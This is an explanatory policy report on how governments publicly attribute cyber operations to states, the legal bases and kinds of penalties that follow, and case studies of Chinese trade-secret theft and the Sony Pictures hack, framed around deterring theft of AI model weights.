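# What states suffered after being publicly blamed for cyber operations, and whether such penalties would deter theft of AI model weights

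## How states are blamed for cyber operations and what penalties can follow

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state, agency or state-linked group carried out a cyber operation, meaning an intrusion into computer systems to copy, alter or destroy data. The US Justice Department first did this in 2014, when it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) counted 164 such accusations by four countries: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. States that were once only accused now accuse others too. China began doing so in 2020, and in June 2023 Russia's security service blamed the US National Security Agency for breaking into thousands of Apple phones.

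Governments that publicly blame a state for a cyber operation usually hope to make the next one less likely, and they often add penalties for that purpose. Seven cases between 2014 and 2026 show what those penalties were in practice: Chinese theft of trade secrets, the Sony Pictures hack, the NotPetya malware, the SolarWinds intrusion, the Exchange server intrusion, the Salt Typhoon intrusions, and the taking of American AI technology. The cases are also relevant to the theft of AI model weights, which governments now worry about. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. A state might steal them to get a leading model without paying to develop one, and to use it outside the developer's control.

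### Tracing an intrusion to a state

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes between identifying the machine used in an operation, the person operating it, and the party ultimately responsible. Each step from one to the next needs different evidence.

To attribute an operation, responders first collect malicious files, the addresses of the servers that controlled them, and other traces from the victim's systems. They rarely catch the intruder in the act (ORF America, 2023), so they use these traces to reconstruct the operation and compare its tools and methods with those of groups they already track. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for practitioners, sorts the clues into six kinds: the victim, the apparent aim, the intruder's working habits, the tools, mistakes that reveal an identity (such as a reused nickname), and the servers and domains behind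 the operation. Any one of these can mislead, since spies and criminals sometimes use the same malware and a careful intruder can plant another group's signature, but a match across several is harder to fake.

This typically yields only the label of a hacking group. Intelligence agencies then try to link the group to a government using intercepted communications, human sources and knowledge of who would have wanted the material. According to Lin, some uncertainty always remains. Occasionally an agency gets lucky, as in April 2018, when Dutch military intelligence found officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, near the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The officers had equipment for intercepting its wifi, and the Dutch escorted them out of the country.

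Announcing the finding is a political decision. A government can instead respond privately by summoning the ambassador, delivering a protest note or sending diplomats home. Rupp and Paulus give several reasons for staying quiet. An announcement can make an intelligence service lose access to the other side's networks, a wrong accusation damages credibility, and an official finding that a state was responsible can affect whether the victims' insurance pays. They conclude that public attributions are probably only a fraction of all attributions. The public record therefore includes only the operations that some government thought worth denouncing.

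Governments that publicly blame a state vary widely in how much evidence they release. In October 2016, two US agencies blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee but offered no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes. An indictment, by contrast, can name individual officers and describe what each did.

A legal claim of responsibility is a further step, and governments can and do accuse each other without taking it. Canada's statement, reproduced by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, defines attribution in law as identifying a state as legally responsible for an internationally wrongful act. This requires an act that breaks international law, a culprit, and a sufficient tie between the two. Under the UK's position, set out in CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*, a state is responsible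 for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The state would therefore be responsible for a contractor who hacks on a ministry's orders, but probably not for a patriotic volunteer whom the ministry merely tolerates.

### The penalties, from lightest to heaviest

A **statement** is the easiest response to make and needs no special legal basis. It damages the accused state's reputation, and that state usually denies the accusation. If the statement includes technical details, the hacking agency may also have to replace exposed tools and servers. A joint statement, which several governments issue together or in coordination, carries more weight mainly because more governments sign it. Rupp and Paulus found that joint statements had become the usual form of international coordination among the four countries they studied.

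An **indictment** charges people under ordinary criminal law. The accused are usually foreign officers or contractors whom prosecutors cannot reach, so a trial is unlikely. They suffer nearly all of the harm, because they can no longer work abroad or travel safely to any country that might extradite them. The agency that employs them loses some anonymity, and the state itself loses very little.

**Blocking sanctions** freeze whatever a listed person or organisation owns within the sanctioning state's reach and ban dealings with them. *The U.S. Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) describes the effect of an American listing as removal from the US financial system. The American freeze also covers companies in which listed persons together own at least half. An intelligence officer with a salary in roubles and no foreign account may hardly notice being listed, while a contractor with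 customers abroad can lose its business. A 2017 US law aimed chiefly at Russia extended the reach of these penalties by threatening "secondary" sanctions against foreigners who knowingly give material support to serious cyber operations, even where neither they nor the transaction fall under American jurisdiction. This gives banks in third countries a reason to avoid dealing with listed persons too.

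In an **expulsion**, a government orders a foreign state's diplomats, or intelligence officers posing as diplomats, to leave. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows this at any time and without a stated reason. The agency that employs them loses its people in the country and their contacts, though it may well not be the agency that did the hacking. The other side commonly expels a similar number in return, so the penalising government loses staff in place too.

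**Trade and technology restrictions** can affect a whole industry. The main American instrument is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. A listed firm may lose components that it cannot buy elsewhere, and if enough firms in one sector are listed, the country's economy suffers. American exporters also lose sales, which gives the American government a reason to hesitate before imposing the restrictions.

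**Covert or military action** is the most severe response. In 2018 Congress authorised the US military to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against continuing campaigns by Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The likely target is the hacking agency's own servers and tools. Outsiders rarely learn of such operations, so a count of penalties based on public documents will miss some. The UN Charter allows armed force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council approval, and none of the seven cases led to armed force.

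The ranking is rough. Sanctions on a major bank would hurt a state more than losing ten embassy staff, and being put on the Entity List has little effect on an institute that buys nothing American.

### The legal bases for sanctions

Most of these penalties use powers that governments had long before hacking, but cyber sanctions needed new rules. President Obama created the American regime in April 2015 with Executive Order 13694 (Federal Register, 2015). The EU followed with *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (Council of the EU, 2019), and Britain replaced the EU rules with its own *Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* (UK government, 2020) when it left the EU.

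| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | April 2015 | May 2019 | December 2020 |
| Who decides on a listing | Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and Secretary of State | Member governments, unanimously | Secretary of State |
| Test | Responsibility for, or complicity in, activity that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy | Responsibility for, or support of, an actual or attempted attack with a (potentially) "significant effect" | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement |
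| Effect | Asset freeze, ban on dealings, entry ban | Asset freeze, ban on providing funds, entry ban | Asset freeze, entry ban and, since 2024, possible disqualification as a company director |

EU listings require unanimity, so one member government can block them. By May 2026, seven years after the regime began, the EU's cyber sanctions list held 19 people and seven organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records a further round in July 2026, against nine Russians and four organisations. Britain has made listing easier. Since April 2025, a minister can use an urgent procedure to copy a listing by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada. The minister then has 56 days, renewable once, to establish grounds for suspicion.

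The European regime also avoids accusing foreign governments. The preamble to the 2019 decision distinguishes sanctions from the attribution of an attack to a foreign state, which remains a sovereign choice for each member state. Poli and Sommario (2023) add that the regime cannot target foreign governments, which is unusual for EU sanctions of this type. The EU can thus sanction a GRU officer while formally leaving open whether Russia was responsible.

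### Why spying draws lighter penalties than sabotage

An espionage operation is an intrusion meant to copy information, while a destructive operation is meant to damage or disable systems or data. An intruder can often use the same access for either, so a victim who discovers the intrusion early may have to guess its purpose. Governments treat the two very differently once they have decided which one occurred.

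One reason governments don't punish all foreign intelligence-gathering is that nearly every capable state spies. A government that did so would condemn the work of its own services and invite the same penalties against their officers.

International law is of little help either. No general treaty bans spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage does not in itself violate that law, although the way a state carries it out may. States disagree on whether entering a foreign network is enough to infringe sovereignty. The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that it was "not yet entirely clear" how the law should deal with the distinctive features of cyberspace. It is easier to argue that a destructive operation breaks the law, because damage on another state's territory is much more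 like the acts that the law already forbids.

The United States has also tried to distinguish spying for the state from stealing for companies. The 2015 order covered attacks on infrastructure, serious disruption of networks and large thefts of trade secrets, but only thefts "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". It did not cover spying such as reading a foreign ministry's mail. In January 2025, President Biden widened the criteria through the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), which names intellectual property and confidential business information. It also adds a separate ground, with no commercial test, for gaining or attempting unauthorised access to American or allied computers where this is likely to pose a significant threat. President Trump kept the new criteria in June 2025 but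 confined them to foreign persons, through the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

European law never required the commercial test. The EU decision covers data theft and interception, even from systems that hold classified information, and the British regulations also cover stolen data. So all three governments now have the legal power to sanction people for espionage, at least in serious cases, though they sometimes choose not to use it.

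### Deterrence as an inequality

Deterrence by punishment means persuading a state not to act by making it expect costs greater than the gain. (Better security, which makes the operation likely to fail, works by another route.) In its simplest form, a state holds back if

G < p × q × C

Here G is the state's gain from the operation, minus the expense of carrying it out. The chance that a government publicly blames the state is p. If it does, the chance that a penalty follows is q, and C is the state's loss from that penalty.

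Suppose a country negotiating fishing quotas considers reading the other delegation's email, and expects to gain $30 million from a better deal. It estimates a 0.5 chance of being publicly blamed, a 0.4 chance of being penalized if blamed, and a cost of $100 million if penalized. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $20 million, so the country goes ahead. If detection improves until blame is certain, the expected cost doubles to $40 million and the country should hold back. But if its officials then notice that accusers rarely follow through, and lower their estimate of the chance of a penalty to 0.2, the expected cost falls back to $20 million and the hacking resumes. At the original odds, only a penalty above $150 million would have deterred the country.

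Governments do not have these numbers. The formula also assumes that a state is a single, risk-neutral decision-maker, but the agency praised for stealing the files is seldom the ministry that deals with the sanctions. It ignores delay, though the gain may arrive within days and the penalty years later, and it omits unannounced penalties. Some officials also value penalties for other reasons, such as disrupting a hacking network. Friedman defends penalties partly on those grounds, while conceding that they need not stop an adversary's operations.

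I find the inequality useful anyway, mostly for keeping apart failures that look alike from outside.

A state may go ahead with a cyber operation because it expects to stay hidden, expects only verbal condemnation, or can bear the penalty. Lin emphasizes the first reason, arguing that an intruder can never be sure of remaining anonymous and that deterrence depends on the risk of exposure. But even certain exposure does little to deter a state if q or C is close to zero.

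C is also easy to overstate. It measures harm to the state, and an asset freeze that ruins one contractor may do almost no harm to the government behind it. Only additional harm counts, so a new sanction on a bank that other sanctions had already cut off adds little. In espionage cases, a penalty also leaves the gain on the other side of the inequality intact, because the state keeps the files it copied.

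### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to all seven cases. What did the state do, and was it espionage, commercial theft or destruction? How long did attribution take, from discovery of the intrusion to the first official accusation? Which penalties followed, and when? Whom did they harm, and how much? What did the state do next?

The last question, whether the penalty changed the state's behaviour, is the hardest to answer well. A state that appears to stop may have had other reasons or become better at hiding, and one that continues might have done more without the penalty. Later behaviour is still the best evidence, and is most informative when the same agency returned to the same kind of target soon after the penalty.

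## Chinese theft of trade secrets, 2014 to 2018: indictments, a sanctions threat and an agreement

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Sixteen months later, on a visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping promised that China would not steal foreign companies' secrets to help its own. Chinese intrusions fell steeply over the same period, and US officials have since cited the episode as proof that charging hackers works. But the fall has several possible explanations besides American pressure, and by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking the promise.

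### The charges against Unit 61398

The five officers served in Unit 61398, a hacking unit that the security firm Mandiant had exposed in February 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes a campaign from 2006 to 2014 against five companies and a trade union.

| Victim | Year of theft | What the hackers took, according to prosecutors |
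| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcoa (aluminium) | 2008 | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about a deal with a Chinese state-owned company |
| Westinghouse (nuclear power) | 2010–2011 | Designs for the pipework of a reactor building; executives' emails about a Chinese business partner |
| U.S. Steel | 2010 | Names and descriptions of company computers, during trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
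| SolarWorld (solar panels) | 2012 | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs and production, and lawyers' advice on a trade case |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | 2012 | Network credentials of almost every employee |
| United Steelworkers (union) | 2012 | Senior staff's emails about strategy in trade disputes |

Much of what was stolen was information that helps one side in a negotiation or lawsuit, rather than technology. That information loses value once the deal closes or the court rules. The charges came two to six years after the thefts, too late to take back any such advantage.

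The grand jury returned 31 counts, including one of economic espionage, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. None of the five defendants has stood trial. Prosecutors did not charge the state-owned companies that stood to gain, although, according to the indictment, Unit 61398 had assigned one officer, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming for one of them, a steel company. That work included creating a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

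The same day, China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated, accused the United States of large-scale hacking of its own, and suspended the two countries' joint working group on cyber issues, according to the ministry's *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014) reports that China also summoned the US ambassador, Max Baucus. The five officers risked arrest abroad. The direct harm to the Chinese state was embarrassment and the loss of a negotiating channel, which the United States lost too.

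One person did go to prison in these years, because he was in a country where he could be arrested. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, in the summer of 2014, and that August American prosecutors charged him with organising the theft of data on American military aircraft. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received a sentence of 46 months.

### The sanctions threat and the agreement

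The executive order of April 2015 let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies involved in hacking. At the end of August, anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese firms and individuals. Fortune (2015) reported that a decision could come within two weeks, shortly before Xi's first state visit. *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* (Paletta and Davis, 2015) reported that officials expected to sanction about five companies, state-owned and private, that they believed had profited from stolen secrets.

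The sanctions threat was much more serious than the indictment, because large companies with foreign customers and dollar accounts could lose a lot of business.

Xi almost immediately sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Communist Party commission that oversees the police and security services. Meng was in Washington from 9 to 12 September. His delegation included officials from the MSS, China's civilian intelligence ministry, according to The Diplomat (2015). He met the homeland security secretary, the FBI director and the national security adviser (American Presidency Project, *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*, 2015). An official told the Washington Post that an all-night session on the Friday produced "substantial agreement". Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, reported that the administration then held back the sanctions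 to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, repeat press reports that China had arrested a handful of hackers at American request.

President Obama made his best-known threat on 16 September, four days after Meng left Washington. He told business leaders that the theft of trade secrets was "an act of aggression that has to stop" and that his government was preparing countermeasures, according to a White House (2015) transcript. If a threat influenced the Chinese government, it was probably the one newspapers reported in August.

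Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out four commitments:

- Each government would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and would cooperate in investigating it as far as its own laws allowed.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or whole industries an edge over their competitors. The ban extended to trade secrets and confidential business information.
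- Both would work towards international norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.
- Ministers would meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015, to review how each side had handled the other's requests. A hotline would deal with disputes over them.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same pledge on intellectual property in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). According to Rollins and colleagues, this was apparently the first time that China had accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for companies. Britain obtained a similar pledge from China in October 2015, and the G20 countries adopted the principle in November.

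The agreement was a loose constraint. The word "knowingly" allowed a ministry to overlook thefts that its contractors carried out as a side business. The reference to "intent" weakened it even more, since the same stolen engine design can serve both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. The agreement provided for no inspections and named no penalty. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (American Presidency Project, 2015) records Obama asking "are words followed by actions?" and saying that sanctions remained available for past as well as future thefts. He also reported Xi's reply that no leader could guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

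The United States gave up little in exchange. It promised not to steal trade secrets, which it said it did not do anyway, and it postponed the sanctions it had threatened.

### Whether the hacking declined, and why

The main public evidence on China's behaviour comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant, used its investigations for clients and its monitoring products to review the activity of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It identified 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which one of these groups had broken into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

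The monthly count fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to the news report *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% drop over two years. But FireEye dated the start of the sustained decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

Some groups kept hacking companies despite the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had been collecting data on navigation software at an American technology company since August 2015 and was still in its network in March 2016. Another kept attacking chemical companies in three countries with the same tools.

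FireEye's counts included only intrusions by groups it already knew, and only those it could see through its own customers and cases. They did not measure the value of what the intruders took. They also combined spying on governments with theft from companies, although the agreement covered only the latter. FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell the two apart without knowing who used the data afterwards.

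American pressure is one explanation for the fall. The sanctions threat of August 2015 cannot have started a decline that was already a year old, but the indictment came at about the right time. NDTV reported that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, cited both the indictment and the embarrassment of his firm's 2013 exposé, though he had an obvious interest in crediting the exposé. James Lewis, writing for CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2016 that the charges had "contributed significantly" to China's decision to make the agreement. Neither man offered evidence from inside the Chinese government. The sanctions threat may have deepened the fall, since the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015. However, FireEye suspected that China might have arranged this lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit, in which case it was not evidence of a change of policy.

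Xi's domestic programme is another possible explanation for the decline in intrusions. From early 2013 he ran an anti-corruption campaign that punished various abuses, including officials and officers using state resources for their own ends. An army hacking unit that lent a programmer to a steel company was an obvious target. In February 2014 he took charge of a new leadership group on internet security, and at the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. The 2015 move came too late to explain a decline in 2014, but the earlier steps fit the timing. Intrusions also fell in countries that had not threatened China, which is consistent with a domestic cause.

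FireEye did describe one group whose behaviour seems better explained by fear of the United States. After 2014 it apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but kept attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, sometimes through American servers. A general clean-up of the army would not obviously produce that pattern. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, because charges that exposed army officers doing favours for a company would have helped a leader who wanted tighter control of the army.

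A third possibility is that much of the theft moved to quieter hackers working for the MSS. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller in volume but "more focused" and "calculated". A later criminal case gives this explanation considerable support.

### The APT10 charges

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with belonging to a hacking group that security firms call APT10. Prosecutors alleged that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the MSS's bureau there. From 2014 onwards, the group broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. A hacker who gets into one provider can use its connections to reach many of its clients. Clients in at least 12 countries had data exposed. In a separate campaign that began around 2006, the group had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies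 and US government agencies. It also took personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel.

The service-provider campaign therefore ran through the years when FireEye's count was falling. One intrusion into a service provider can yield more than dozens of the older kind, so a 90% fall in intrusions does not imply that theft fell by anything close to 90%. American pressure did not stop the Chinese state from stealing companies' secrets. At most, the evidence supports the claim that it helped to reduce the army's noisy commercial hacking, by an amount that nobody outside China can measure.

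US officials had been moving towards this view for some time, some faster than others. In December 2016, after the third ministerial meeting on cybercrime, national security adviser Susan Rice was still stressing "the importance of fully adhering" to the commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China was still using intrusions to obtain American firms' commercial information, in breach of the agreement, Asia Times reported. That July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By November, USTR had found that the thefts had grown more frequent and sophisticated since March, FreightWaves reported, and Rob Joyce, a senior National Security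 Agency official, had said publicly that China was well beyond the bounds of what it had promised.

The penalty for APT10 was lighter than what the United States had threatened in 2015. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined the accusation on the day of the charges, and Britain said that China had also broken its 2015 pledge to London. But the US Treasury imposed no sanctions, and neither of the men charged has been arrested. The EU sanctioned Zhang, another alleged member of the group and the Tianjin company in July 2020, nineteen months after the charges and about six years after the service-provider campaign began.

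Between the 2015 agreement and the end of 2018, the United States never carried out its threat to sanction firms that profited from hacking, even after it had accused China of breaking the deal. Chinese officials had good reason to think a penalty less likely than before. Prosecutors did file many more charges. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Maurer and Hinck, 2019) counted 24 cases against 93 foreigners since 2013, for hacking and online influence operations by several states, with 16 of the cases filed after January 2017. It concluded that such charges do not hurt a state enough to make it stop, and that each new one has less diplomatic effect because governments come to expect them. It still found some value in charges, for example in scaring off contractors who want to travel.

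One Chinese company did suffer badly for alleged theft in this period. In October 2018 the Commerce Department cut off Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed maker of memory chips, from American equipment and components. Prosecutors charged it the same week with stealing designs from the American firm Micron. It had to halt production within months. The case shows how trade restrictions can hurt a firm that depends on foreign machinery, but the restrictions were hardly a penalty for state hacking, since the alleged thieves were mostly former Micron employees who took files with them. An American judge acquitted the company in 2024.

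### The tariffs of 2018

The 2018 tariffs were the heaviest measure the United States took against China in these years, and cyber theft was part of the official justification. In August 2017 USTR had opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The investigation addressed four issues, according to Morrison's *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*. Three of them did not involve hacking: pressure on American firms to hand over technology, unfair terms for licensing it, and state-directed purchases of American companies.

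The fourth practice was hacking. In the memorandum that ordered tariffs, published in the Federal Register (2018), President Trump found that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions" into American companies' networks. According to USTR, government economists estimated the damage from all four practices combined, not hacking alone, at $50 billion a year.

By the end of September 2018 the tariffs covered a large share of trade, with the United States charging 25% on about $50 billion of yearly imports from China and 10% on another $200 billion. If import volumes stayed the same, the duties would total $32.5 billion a year. Splitting that evenly among the four findings would assign about $8 billion a year to hacking.

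That sum would be a misleading measure of what hacking cost China, partly because an even split is arbitrary. American importers paid the duties, and Chinese exporters did not cut their prices enough to absorb much of them, so China's loss was mainly in sales. China also imposed retaliatory tariffs, which hurt American farmers and manufacturers.

More importantly, a penalty deters hacking only if a state can avoid it by not hacking. If the MSS had stopped every commercial theft in early 2018, the other three findings and Trump's long-standing complaint about the trade deficit would have remained, and the tariffs would very probably have gone ahead. Hacking may therefore have added almost nothing to the penalties China faced. The deal that the two countries signed in January 2020 also suggests this. It required China to treat electronic intrusions as a form of trade-secret theft in its own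 law, but it also committed China to buying an extra $200 billion of American goods and services, and it left most of the tariffs in place.

### The personnel records

In the summer of 2015, while US officials were drafting sanctions over trade secrets, the government was also dealing with a breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), its human resources agency. Hackers had copied records from background checks on about 21.5 million people, including the questionnaires in which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Two days before Obama and Xi announced their agreement, OPM estimated that the hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million.

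The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect in June 2015 and expressed some professional admiration for the operation. The Obama administration never formally accused China of it. A State Department report blamed Chinese hackers in June 2016, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*, but no penalty followed.

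Officials had left the OPM breach out of the planned sanctions because they regarded it as traditional intelligence work, according to CIO's *U.S. readies sanctions against China for cyber-spying* (2015). Obama explained the reasoning on 16 September, saying that all states, including the United States, gather intelligence, and that his government would try to stop China from getting state secrets, "but we understand you're going to be trying to do that". The severity of the threatened penalty thus depended on what the thief wanted the information for, and hardly at all on how much damage the theft did. The agreement made the same distinction and would not have prohibited another breach of OPM for intelligence purposes.

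## The Sony Pictures hack, 2014: sanctions on a state already under sanctions

About six months before the OPM breach came to light, the Obama administration responded much more forcefully to the hacking of Sony Pictures, the Hollywood studio. It accused North Korea in less than four weeks and imposed sanctions two weeks later. The attackers had wrecked computers and tried to suppress a film, so nobody could excuse the operation as ordinary spying. But the United States had been sanctioning North Korea since the 1950s and had few ties left to cut.

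### The attack

On 24 November 2014, a message from hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace appeared on screens at Sony Pictures, according to the study *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas*. They had got into the network by sending malware to employees, and they copied business files, staff's personal details and private emails, some of which they put online. Then they began wiping machines. Gregory Touhill, a homeland security official, told a House Committee on Foreign Affairs briefing (*The North Korean Threat*, 2015) that the malware attacked the master boot record, the instructions a computer needs to start up and find its files. Thousands of computers stopped working, and Sony took its whole network offline.

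The hackers objected to *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two journalists to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. They threatened Sony's employees and any cinema that showed the film. The large American chains refused to screen it, and Sony cancelled its release. After President Obama called the cancellation a mistake, Sony released the film online and in some cinemas. North Korea therefore got only part of what it wanted.

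*Sony Pegs Initial Cyber-Attack Losses at $35 Million* (eWeek, 2015) reported that Sony spent about $15 million on investigation and repairs by the end of December and expected to spend another $20 million by the end of March. *Sony trims 2014 loss forecast as flash Q3 data beats estimates* (International Business Times UK, 2015) reported that the parent company expected yearly revenue of more than $60 billion and told investors that the effect on its results would "not be material". Ed Royce, who chaired the House committee, spoke of damage in the hundreds of millions but gave no source. Sony's $35 million leaves out lost ticket sales and the harm to employees.

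### The accusation and the promised response

Sony called in the FBI within hours, and on 19 December the bureau blamed the North Korean government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives three reasons. The wiping malware shared lines of code and encryption methods with earlier North Korean malware. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources.

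*More Sanctions on North Korea After Sony Case* (Sanger and Schmidt, 2015) reports that several security firms suspected skilled hackers had fooled the intelligence agencies into blaming North Korea. North Korea denied involvement. The criminal case that prosecutors made public in 2018 contained much more detail, including email accounts and aliases that tied the Sony attack to other operations.

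On the day of the accusation, Obama promised to "respond proportionally", at a time and in a manner of his choosing, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President in Year-End Press Conference* (2014). A few days later he called the hack "cybervandalism" and said it was not an act of war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That made a military response very unlikely.

### The internet outage

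On 22 December North Korea's internet connection failed for more than nine hours. Many people assumed this was the American response. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014) noted that the government might instead have disconnected the country, or that China might have cut it off, since all North Korean networks relied on the Chinese state company China Unicom.

The available evidence suggests that the United States did not carry out the attack on North Korea's internet. North Korea Tech's *North Korea’s Internet back after probable attack* (2014) reports that Arbor Networks, a firm that monitors attacks that flood networks with traffic, said this one did not look like a government's work and noted online posts hinting at activist hackers. Two senior American officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press (2015) that it was not an American operation.

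In March 2015, however, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House homeland security committee, called the outage retaliation for the hack without saying who was responsible, according to The Japan Times' *North Korea Web outage was reprisal for Sony hack, U.S. lawmaker says* (2015). A week later, Yonhap News Agency's *U.S. did carry out cyber operations in response to N.K.'s hack* (2015) relayed a report that the United States had carried out limited cyber operations against North Korea, but that these had not caused the outage. This seems to reconcile the accounts. If the report is right, the United States imposed a covert penalty whose effects outsiders cannot estimate. The outage can't have done much harm, whoever caused it, because very few North Koreans had internet access.

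### The sanctions of January 2015

Obama signed Executive Order 13687 on 2 January 2015. *Imposing Additional Sanctions With Respect To North Korea* (Federal Register, 2015) gives three grounds for the order: the "destructive, coercive" cyber operations of November and December 2014, violations of UN resolutions, and human rights abuses. The order allows the Treasury to freeze the assets of any North Korean government body or official, any official of the ruling party, and anyone who gives them material support, without having to show that the target hacked anything.

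It used the order the same day against three organisations and ten people.

| Listed on 2 January 2015 | Role | Already under US sanctions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB) | Military intelligence; runs many of the country's cyber operations | Yes |
| Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID) | Main arms dealer | Yes |
| Korea Tangun Trading Corporation | Trading company linked to the weapons programme | Yes |
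| Ten individuals | Officials of the two trading companies, including representatives in Iran, Syria, Russia, China and Namibia | Apparently not |

The last column follows the Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Imposition of Sanctions Pursuant to Executive Order 13687 on January 2, 2015* (2015), which amends the organisations' existing entries but adds entries for the ten people.

Officials conceded that they could not show that any of the ten had taken part in the attack. Most of them sold weapons. Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had named General Kim Yong Chol, the head of the RGB, as the man who probably ordered the hack, but the Treasury had already sanctioned him. (A Kim Yong Chol does appear among the ten, but he was a KOMID representative in Iran.)

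The listings probably made work harder for a few arms salesmen who needed bank accounts in third countries. Daniel Glaser, a senior Treasury official, told the House committee that the aim was to cut off a source of hard currency. Any lost arms sales would have cost the state money, but no public estimate of them exists. The RGB, the only listed body connected to the hack, was already under a freeze, so the second one added almost nothing.

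### The criminal charges

Prosecutors unsealed the first charges in September 2018, almost four years after the attack. The complaint named Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for more than a decade for Chosun Expo Joint Venture. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes the company as a front with offices in China and North Korea and ties to military intelligence. Its programmers did ordinary work for paying clients around the world and also hacked for the state. The complaint covered the Sony hack, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the WannaCry malware of 2017. The Treasury sanctioned Park and the company the day the complaint was unsealed.

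The company had foreign clients to lose, so sanctions may have hurt it more than they hurt the targets of 2015. But the state could move the company's programmers to another front company.

In February 2021 the Justice Department unsealed a wider indictment that added two more alleged RGB hackers, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. The department's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) describes attempts to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion, mostly from banks and cryptocurrency companies.

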